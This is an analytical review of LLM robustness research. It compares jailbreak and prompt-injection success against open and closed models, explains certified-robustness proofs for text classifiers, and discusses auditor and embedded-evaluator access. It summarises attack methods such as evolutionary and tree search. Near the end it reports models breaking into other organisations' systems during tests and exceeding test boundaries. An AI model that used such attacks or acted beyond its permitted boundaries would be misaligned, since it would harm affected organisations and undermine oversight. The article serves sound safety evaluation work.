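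Most attempts in the contest failed, but the success rate depended heavily on the model. In one challenge, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with less than 1% against GPT-5 Mini with the same defence. Both models are closed, so hidden weights can't explain the difference.

### Do hidden weights protect a model?

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend searching in the text itself. Gradient attacks also need a lot of computation. With its usual settings, GCG tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a 20-token string. The evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

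If text search works better than gradients, hiding a model's weights protects it less than one might expect. But the study provides little direct evidence for this comparison, because it used gradients against only one of the twelve defences, a prompt called RPO that is designed to prevent jailbreaks. Against RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Besides the model's replies, reinforcement learning used the probability that the model gave to the attacker's target text to compute its scores, a signal that the provider of a closed model can withhold.

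The evolutionary search provides better evidence because it needed only the target's visible behaviour and a score from another LLM, plus the filter's confidence score when a filter protected the target. The researchers ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an LLM handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while a planted instruction tries to redirect it. The success rates below are averages over eight set-ups, seven with different defences and one with no added defence. The last column shows the rate for the set-up with no added defence.

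| Model | Static attack, success | Evolutionary search, success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (closed) | 0% | 65% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 19% | 91% | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26% | 91% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained to resist injections | 3% | 89% | 37 |

The search succeeded as often against Gemini as against the original Llama, and about as quickly, even though it had no access to Gemini's weights. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the attacks, which may have made them more effective against that model.

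The static test also greatly overstated the benefit of the extra training. On that test, the training cut the success rate against Llama from 26% to 3%. But the search succeeded almost as often against the trained version as against the original, though it needed more queries.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues think that running several searches in parallel would break it too. This is plausible, given how much the runs varied and how well human attackers did in the contest, but they didn't test it.

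Access to the weights still helps an attacker. Anyone who downloads a model can run the same text search without paying a provider for each query. They can also use attacks based on gradients, which revealed a weakness in Qwen3-4B that Ehghaghi and colleagues' rewriting attack missed. Hiding the weights keeps attackers from using the model's gradients, but the text search worked without access to the weights.

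### Twenty models and many attacks

In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit of 37 jailbreak methods, some of which use images, and tested 20 models on HarmBench, a standard set of disallowed requests. All the tests were black-box. DeepSeek-V3.2 helped write the attacks, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

Only GPT-5.2 (22.9%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.4%), both closed models, had average attack success rates below 30%. The researchers nonetheless describe open and closed models as "comparable" and say that keeping a model closed gives no real protection against sophisticated attacks.

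Their averages aren't directly comparable, because only half the models faced the image attacks. The next table uses only the text attacks, which all 20 models faced, and separates the eight closed models from the twelve open-weight ones.

| Attack | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 26 text attacks | 39% | 56% |
| Fixed templates (Jailbroken) | 28% | 51% |
| An LLM rewrites the request after each reply (PAIR) | 61% | 85% |
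| Several LLMs plan a conversation (X-Teaming) | 83% | 93% |
| Several LLMs develop new attacks (EvoSynth) | 97% | 100% |

The closed models resisted attacks better on average, but the gap falls from 24 percentage points with fixed templates to about 3 with EvoSynth. EvoSynth succeeded on at least 99% of requests for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, where it succeeded on 74%. The gap has to shrink when both success rates approach 100%, so a small gap doesn't show that the models are equally hard to break. EvoSynth might need far more attempts on some models than on others. Still, the results suggest that keeping a model closed won't stop an attacker who can choose the best method.

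The average gap also depends heavily on two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without them, the closed average rises from 39% to 46%. The closed Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 68%, higher than all but two of the open models. The open-weight MiniMax-M2 averaged 39%, about the same as the closed GPT-5.1. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max averaged 38%, compared with 42% and 49% for two of its open Qwen3 models. Some developers seem to have put more effort or skill into resisting jailbreaks, and the two that did best happen to keep these models closed.

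The attacker may have suited some targets better than others. A DeepSeek model helped to write the attacks, and the two DeepSeek targets had the highest averages, both about 72%. This could be a coincidence, but repeating the test with an attacker from another developer would show whether the choice of attacker affected the ranking.

A filter could explain some of the closed models' low rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 0% on ten of the 26 text attacks, as one would expect if a filter recognised and blocked them. But training could have the same effect, since MiniMax-M2 also had a rate of 0% on three attacks.

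### Differences that exist before any attack

Another difficulty is that models can differ widely in how often they refuse plain requests. An older comparison, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against five DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models were distilled, meaning their developers had trained them on a larger model's output. The table shows how often the newest GPT model and the largest DeepSeek model tested gave a disallowed reply.

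| Attack | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | DeepSeek 32B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a plain request) | 9.7% | 40.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 2.6% | 41.2% |
| Persuasive rewording | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Tree search (TAP-T) | 57.7% | 52.8% |

The DeepSeek model complied with 40% of the requests without any attack, and human-written jailbreaks barely changed that rate. Most of its 39-point gap with GPT-4 Turbo on those prompts therefore reflects how seldom it refused in the first place. GPT-4 Turbo refused far more plain requests, but the tree search raised its compliance rate by 48 points, compared with 13 for DeepSeek, and left it slightly worse off. A tester would have judged the closed model much safer using only the human-written prompts, but slightly less safe using only the tree search.

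The study also tested PAIR, which adapts to each reply, but those results may contain a copying error, because each GPT-4 version has exactly the same rate for PAIR as for a different attack that reuses strings from gradient search. Wu and colleagues say that OpenAI's interface added no moderation to the replies. If so, the GPT results reflect the models' behavior and not a filter on their output.

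### Three closed models from one developer

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three more recent closed models from Anthropic (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five LLM judges, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
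|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, success | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, success | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, success | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Attempts that received a reply (rewording and tree search) | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Tree search, success when the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or putting it in a template, hardly ever worked. The comparison with tree search somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each of the six disguises tried on a request counted as a separate attempt, while all of tree search's attempts on a request counted as one. If the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, trying all six disguises would have worked on about 1% of requests. Tree search's advantage is therefore at least eightfold, but may be less than the fiftyfold difference in the table.

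Fable 5 looks considerably more robust to tree search than Opus 4.8, but almost all of the difference disappears if we count only attempts that received a reply. Franco interprets this as Fable 5 declining to answer more often, though a filter outside the model could also produce empty replies. Counting only replies is also an imperfect comparison because each model replied to a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may have returned no reply to the prompts most likely to cause a harmful one.

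The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst on both attacks that were run against all three models. Franco used a newer attacking model for it than for the other two, so some of the apparent decline may come from a better attacker. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

These rates are far below the near-100% rates in *OpenRT*, partly because Franco judged success more strictly. During the attacks, a single LLM flagged apparent successes, and the panel later confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of them, depending on the attack and the model. The judges also disagreed with each other. One rated 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four rated 58% to 67% harmful. Wang and colleagues relied on one judge, so their rates could be too high.

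The tree search also ran for only three rounds, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first. Franco concludes that further rounds would add little, but three rounds are too few to show what an attacker could do with the hundreds of queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. A different attack gives his conclusion some support. It made up to 96 attempts per request and succeeded on 7.7% of requests to Opus 4.8, though that test covered fewer kinds of request.

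Franco didn't test an open-weight model as a target, but he used two as attackers. Both were versions of Qwen that someone had altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals and then doesn't need a jailbreak, whereas the user of a closed model has to find a prompt that works. Jailbreak rates don't capture this important difference.

### The same filter on open and closed models

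Testers can separate a filter's effect from the model's by putting the same filter in front of several models. Nasr and colleagues did this with four filters that look for injected instructions. The table shows the success rate of the evolutionary search and, in brackets, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the model completed.

| Added filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | GPT-5 Mini (closed) | Llama-3.3-70B |
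|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (74%) | 75% (72%) | 100% (57%) |
| PromptGuard | 94% (72%) | 75% (77%) | 99% (58%) |
| Model Armor | 90% (59%) | 56% (61%) | 82% (51%) |
| Protect AI | 90% (39%) | 81% (42%) | 94% (29%) |
| PIGuard | 71% (39%) | 49% (54%) | 61% (31%) |

On average, the filters cut the attack success rate by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for GPT-5 Mini and 16 for Llama, so the open model benefited at least as much as the closed ones. PIGuard gave the most protection, but with it Gemini and Llama completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before. A provider would probably have to make such a filter less strict before using it in a product, and the less strict filter could be easier to get past.

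An undisclosed filter could make one model appear harder to attack than another. Without a filter, the search succeeded every time against both Gemini and Llama. If only Gemini had PIGuard in front of it, an outsider would measure an attack success rate of 71% for Gemini and 100% for Llama, even though the same filter lowers Llama's rate to 61%.

The difference between GPT-5 Mini and Llama is harder to explain. With no added filter on either model, the search's success rate was 25 percentage points lower against GPT-5 Mini than against Llama, and the median successful attack took about four times as many queries. The cause could be OpenAI's training or a safeguard in its service that the researchers couldn't see. The search budget may also matter, since the researchers stopped each search after 800 queries and ran it only once per scenario.

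## Mathematical guarantees

A defence can survive every attack its designers try and still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no attack can change the model's answer to a particular input as long as the perturbation stays within a stated size.

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack breaks 30 of a model's 100 correct answers, at most 70 are robust, and a stronger attack could lower that number. If a certificate also proves that 40 of the answers are robust, the true number is between 40 and 70.

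The proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that called every review positive could be certified on every review, so researchers usually count only certified answers that are also correct.

### Masking words and taking a vote

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, a defence with one of the simplest proofs. RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides a different random selection of words in each, has a classifier label every copy, and returns the most common label. If each copy shows only a few words, most copies won't include any that an attacker has altered.

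Suppose the text has n words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker has replaced d. The proof goes like this:

1. There are C(n, k) equally likely ways to choose the kept words, and C(n−d, k) of them avoid every altered word.
2. The chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is therefore Δ = 1 − C(n−d, k)/C(n, k).
3. A copy that shows none is identical to a copy of the original text with the same words hidden, so it gets the same label.
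4. Let p be the share of copies of the original text that get the right label. At worst, every copy that shows an altered word changes from right to wrong, which lowers the share by Δ.
5. If p − Δ is above 0.5, the right label still wins the vote.

For a 20-word text with two words kept and p = 0.8, the numbers are:

| Altered words | Δ | p − Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.605 |
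| 3 | 0.284 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.432 |

The guarantee covers any three replacements, including misspellings, anywhere in the text. It doesn't establish whether four replacements could fool the classifier.

A 20-word text has only 190 such copies, so a tester could label them all and calculate p exactly. A 40-word text with four words kept has 91,390, so a tester would normally label a sample and use a lower confidence bound for p. If 80 of 100 sampled copies get the right label, the 95% lower bound is about 0.72, enough to certify two altered words. If 4,000 of 5,000 get the right label, the bound is about 0.79, enough to certify three.

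Masking also lowers accuracy. With one altered word, Δ is k/n, so the proof can work only if each copy hides more than half the text. In the journal version of the RanMASK paper, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on masked text. On news topics, its accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. On film-review snippets, it fell from 92.4% with 20% hidden to 49.6% with 90% hidden, about the same as guessing. Many words in a news story point to its topic, but a short review may contain only one word that shows the writer's opinion, and most copies would hide it.

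Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half the news texts against changes to any five words, and more than half the reviews against changes to any two. Both figures are probably too high. Their test multiplies Δ by β, the fraction of copies showing an altered word that were labeled correctly before the alteration. This is valid if β is known for the words the attacker chooses, but they used the average over all copies. An attacker would choose the most informative words, and copies showing those words are labeled correctly more often than average. In the 20-word example, using the average would extend the guarantee from three words to four.

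Their published procedure also returns the first number of words that fails the test, when it should return the last that passes. This would explain why they report a one-word guarantee for reviews with only 20% of the words hidden. At that rate, 80% of the copies would show the altered word, so the proof could guarantee at most 20% of the votes. Correcting this error alone would lower the figures from five and two to four and one.

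### Synonyms, insertions and deletions

Certificates for word substitution date from 2019. Zeng and colleagues describe the early ones as using the model's weights to cover every combination of synonyms from a fixed list. For each word, the method starts with a range of embeddings that includes all its synonyms, then calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce. If the right label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no combination can change the answer. But the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, which makes the method hard to use on models as large as BERT.

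SAFER (2020) avoided this problem by having the model classify copies of the text, each with random synonyms swapped in, and taking a vote. Like the earlier methods, it assumes that the attacker uses the same synonyms as the defender. BERT-Attack generates its own substitutes, so it isn't limited to those synonyms.

RanMASK needs no list of synonyms, but its proof assumes that the number of words stays the same. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that its guarantee therefore no longer holds if an attacker inserts even one word. Their method deletes random words instead of masking them, and its certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. Deleting an inserted word leaves no trace of where it was. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method for classifiers with two labels, and *CERT-ED* extended it to more than two.

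With two labels, the prediction stays correct after r edits if p − (1 − qʳ) is above 0.5, where q is the chance of deleting each word. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.8, the guarantee covers three edits. The table shows results for RoBERTa classifiers trained on texts with words deleted, using the best of three deletion rates between 80% and 95%.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with deletion | Median edits certified |
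|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

These limits are small compared with what real attacks change. Eight edits in a 385-word article amount to about 2% of the words, whereas TextFooler changed 12.8% of the words in Yelp reviews and BERT-Attack changed 4.1%. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the method by letting the deletion rate vary.

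### Attacks and proofs on the same defences

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used strong attacks to find upper bounds on robustness and proofs to find lower bounds. They studied jailbreaks using 50 disallowed requests. Their white-box attack added 20 tokens to a request, choosing them by searching against the whole defended system, including any filter.

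When the attack search ran on an undefended Llama-3-8B and its results were replayed with a perplexity filter, the model refused every request. When the search included the filter, the model refused none. Across four deterministic defences and three open-weight models, the refusal rate was 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2% in the other. The judge only checked for set refusal phrases, so some of the attack's successes may have been harmless replies.

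Small mistakes in an attack can hide a weakness this large. In a shorter version of the test with the perplexity filter, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when the tokens the search optimised differed from those the model finally read, for example because of an extra space. Using gradients to choose candidate tokens lowered the rate from 88% to 43%.

Defences that randomly change the input did far better, with refusal rates of 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues consider these rates very loose upper bounds. Twenty tokens are enough to add an instruction not to answer the request, and their detector classified one text with such an instruction as safe. The search often misses changes like this because randomness makes it hard to tell which edits help.

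Work on classifiers supports this explanation. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reran its defence 1,000 times on texts that had fooled it once, and the defence usually classified most of them correctly. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on news topics, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 42.7% when the defence averaged the classifier's scores over the masked copies and 55.1% when it counted votes. Voting probably helped in part because it gave the attack's search less information.

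Chen and colleagues certified lower bounds for a safety detector, an LLM prompted to label each request safe or unsafe. They replaced each token with a random one 10% of the time, had another model repair the text, and gave the result to the detector. With GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 tokens replaced by an attacker. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B, where the defence changed 25% of the tokens and the attacker couldn't alter the first ten, the average was 6.41. This guarantee doesn't cover an arbitrary string added to the end.

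Even these small guarantees depend on an unusual voting rule. If the defence masks each token with probability q, the bound for d altered tokens is p − (1 − qᵈ), much like the one for deletion. With q = 0.1 and two altered tokens, 99% of the copies could show an altered token, so even p = 1 guarantees only 1% of the votes. Chen and colleagues therefore flagged a request if more than 0.0046% of its copies (about one in 22,000) looked harmful. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average guarantee fell to zero. They chose the low threshold after finding no false alarms in 100,000 copies of each harmless test prompt, but had no separate set of prompts to check it on.

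A guarantee can be too large. The researchers estimated that a harmful request stayed harmful after any 2.12 token changes on average, so an average guarantee of 2.02 is close to the most a detector should have. When GPT-4o repaired masked requests for a Llama detector, the average guarantee rose to 2.76. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request after the harmful words were gone, so the detector might flag a text that had become harmless. The same problem affects ordinary questions, because adding "not" can reverse the correct answer, and a guarantee that covers every one-word edit would require the model to keep its old answer.

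### Long texts and free-form answers

As a text gets longer, certificates cover a smaller share of it. Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times, which raised their estimate of how many changes a request could withstand from 2.12 to 14.60. With 25% of tokens masked, the number of changes they could certify rose only from 1.44 to 6.84. That number couldn't have exceeded seven, because 0.25⁷ is about 0.00006, just above their threshold, and 0.25⁸ is below it.

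An ordinary majority vote has a similar limit. Suppose an attacker can replace 20 words (5%) of a 400-word text. The proof then works only if each copy shows at most 13 words, even if every copy of the original gets the right label. Thirteen scattered words may reveal the topic of a news story but would rarely be enough to answer a question about it.

Free-form replies are even harder to certify because two good replies seldom have the same wording, so counting identical replies doesn't work. A judge could label each reply acceptable or not, but the proof would then depend on the judge. The bound is also too weak for a chatbot. With 25% of tokens masked and two altered, it guarantees at most that 6% of replies are acceptable. A detector can raise an alarm based on such a small share, but a chatbot with only 6% acceptable replies would be useless.

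*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adds that the theory for images relies on continuous noise, which has no direct equivalent for tokens, and that a guarantee for LLMs must also account for how a model generates text one token at a time. The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a guarantee usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, and its own guarantee covers changes to images but not to text. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to make guarantees for LLMs more efficient to compute.

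### What access a proof needs

Voting methods need only the model's outputs, so an outsider can certify a closed model by paying for enough queries. If each query cost a hundredth of a cent, running 5,000 copies of a question would cost 50 cents, and running a million would cost $100. Chen and colleagues used a million copies of each request, and computing all their certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics cards.

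The guarantee applies to the model combined with the voting procedure, so someone who sends the closed model a question once, in the normal way, gets no protection. The proof also can't show whether the network or a hidden filter produced the stable answers.

Outsiders may also get weaker guarantees for a closed model if they can't train it to handle masked text, the way Zeng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa. A capable model may partly make up for the missing training. Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models to repair masked requests without extra training. The open models followed the instructions poorly, and the average certificate size was zero with both Vicuna and Llama-3, while GPT-4o produced useful certificates.

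A certificate is based on votes from one version of a model, so it lapses when the model changes. The provider of a closed model can change it without notice, whereas a certificate for downloaded weights stays valid as long as the user keeps the same set-up.

Proofs that calculate ranges through the network need the weights themselves, so outsiders can produce or check them only for open-weight models.

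## Access to closed models and what follows from it

Anyone with an account can send altered text to a closed model and read its answers. A few organisations get further access, usually under private agreements with the developer. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* describes agreements from August 2024 that let a US government institute test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release. A year later, the two companies tested each other's models and, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Ordinary customers can't have these safeguards relaxed, so they can't tell how much of a closed product's robustness comes from the model itself.

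### What outputs alone can establish

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an auditor of an AI system needs at least the ability to query it. The same training data or code can produce models that behave quite differently, so only testing the finished model shows how it will behave for users. Querying also reveals few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on many models.

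They treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) measure how far a model f exceeds some limit, so that f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a limit on the worst case,

g(f) = max_{x ∈ S} ℓ(f(x), x) − η

where S is the set of inputs the rule covers, ℓ is the loss on each and η is the highest loss allowed. A limit on average fragility would replace the maximum with an average.

Suppose a rule allows a model to get at most 5% of misspelled questions wrong, counting only questions it gets right in their original form. An auditor can test this using only the model's answers. Say the auditor tries 400 of these questions at random, and the model gets 32 (8%) wrong. If the true failure rate were 5%, a sample would contain at least 32 failures less than 1% of the time, so the auditor can conclude that the model breaks the rule.

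If the model gets 20 wrong, exactly 5%, the sample doesn't settle whether it is robust. The model then passes if the auditor has to prove that it is fragile, and fails if the developer has to prove that it is robust. Cen and Alur point out that putting the burden of proof on the auditor gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible, while putting it on developers gives them a reason to offer evidence.

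Worst-case limits are much harder to check from outputs. One wrong answer can prove that a model breaks such a limit, but right answers can't prove that it complies unless the auditor tries every permitted edit. If one edit in a million makes the model fail, 10,000 edits chosen at random will miss it about 99% of the time. An adaptive search is more likely to find a failure, but finding none still doesn't prove that the model complies.

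Cen and Alur also say that output-only results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim seems too strong for a model on a provider's servers, because the provider could treat the auditor's account differently or change the model after the audit. They list manipulation by developers as an open problem.

### The case for more access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that seeing only a model's outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. An outsider can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault. When an output-only test finds a failure, it reveals little about the cause, so the developer may train on the failed examples and leave the problem in place.

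Access to internal states could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can try many conversations and report that none contained flattery. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier using the model's internal states couldn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, because the model would then be less likely to treat them differently. A similar test for typos would check whether the internal states for a misspelled word become indistinguishable from those for the correct word. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

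Their claim that attacks with gradients are stronger holds better for images than for text. They acknowledge that some output-only attacks on language models are competitive, and Nasr and colleagues later used attacks without gradients to break most of the defences they tested. The better argument for giving testers gradients is that gradients help them find different failures, as Ehghaghi and colleagues did in Qwen3-4B.

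Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. Google argued against source code access when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point about average accuracy, since nobody could work out from source code how many misspelled questions a model will get right. But source code could show whether a spelling corrector changes the questions before they reach the model.

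The access a tester needs therefore depends on the question. The table gives the least access that can answer each one.

| Question | Least access needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How much do typos and rewording lower the average score? | Outputs | Whether the model or something around it deserves the credit |
| How badly can an attacker make the model fail? | Outputs to prove that a failure exists; gradients and internal states to search thoroughly | Whether a better search would find more |
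| Does the robustness come from the model or a filter? | Outputs with the filter on and off | Whether the provider uses other safeguards |
| Which part of the network fails? | Internal states that the tester can read and change | Whether the same part matters for other edits |
| Would retraining help? | Fine-tuning on altered text; gradients for training on altered embeddings | Whether the training protects against new attacks |
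| Can someone else repeat the result? | The same version and settings, for as long as anyone wants to check | Very little, if the first tester recorded the settings |

Voting methods partly avoid the need for internal access when assessing worst-case robustness, because an auditor can compute their certificates from outputs alone. Replicating a result seems to need the least access, but outsiders can't ensure that it stays possible for a closed model, because the provider may retire the version tested.

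### Two scales of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access that outside evaluators might get into three levels, each including everything in the one before. The paper is about testing for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, but a robustness tester would need much the same access.

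| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, written-out reasoning, versions without refusal training, filters on or off | Hidden instructions, list of safeguards, topics left out of training | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning, the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
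| AL3 | Gradients, internal states, fine-tuning with a custom loss, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Even AL1 access would resolve much of the confusion in comparisons of open and closed models, because testers could switch off the filters and read the hidden instructions. Evaluators have often had less access than that. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues also said in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements.

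The main objection to more access is the risk of leaks. An evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from token probabilities, and someone with access to gradients might reconstruct some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues think that developers could manage these risks with controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements, and that AL2 is already feasible.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a second scale, for audits of whole companies. They describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain.

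| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, token scores, filters on or off, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to internals, removal of all safeguards, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
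| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see, so a company could in principle give them a more robust version than its customers use. At AAL-2, they would compare the tested model's statistical behaviour with the public model's. That check would also catch some of the unannounced updates that make closed models hard to study over time.

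This kind of audit covers far more than altered text, but few university researchers could pay for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors who work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the demand for them.

The labels can also mislead because papers define them differently. Brundage and colleagues put token scores in their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues put token probabilities in their second. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from grey-box access, but Charnock and colleagues include it. A robustness study that lists what its testers could see and change is easier to interpret than one that gives only a level.

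### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that these steps are voluntary and that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess.

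Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

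OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months on this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will analyse those of OpenAI's models.

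Assessors can get far more access than customers do. Depending on their task, they may see saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to a list from OpenAI quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Goodfire's task comes closest to the white-box test that no outsider had yet piloted in January. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. None of the four assessments tests whether typos or rewording make the models answer ordinary questions wrongly, so outsiders probably won't learn much from them about the robustness gap.

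Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

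More access is also of limited use if investigators don't have time to work through the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site. The team had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones isn't neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

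Evaluators also need permission to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even though both had publicly supported editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and that it normally redacts only confidential information.

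Apollo Research's terms show how such a compromise can work. According to the announcement, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions and say which questions it couldn't assess, so readers can at least tell whether a test found nothing or was never run.

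### Restricted models, terms of use and the law

The public can't query some of the most important models. OpenAI's assessors will see selected unreleased models, but thezvi notes that Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may find a company's best-known product well controlled and miss a riskier version elsewhere, such as an internal tool with more permissions.

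Testers may also get a special version that customers don't. In August, OpenAI (2026) explained that some outside cybersecurity tests use models with lowered safeguards to measure what the models can do. Results from such a version are better evidence about the underlying model than about the public product. Testing these versions also carries risks. Two testing partners identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries.

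Researchers without a special agreement have to follow the provider's terms of use, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. Testing a model on misspelled exam questions is unlikely to break these terms, but testing jailbreaks might, and the provider can close the researcher's account. The provider may be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker by their prompts alone.

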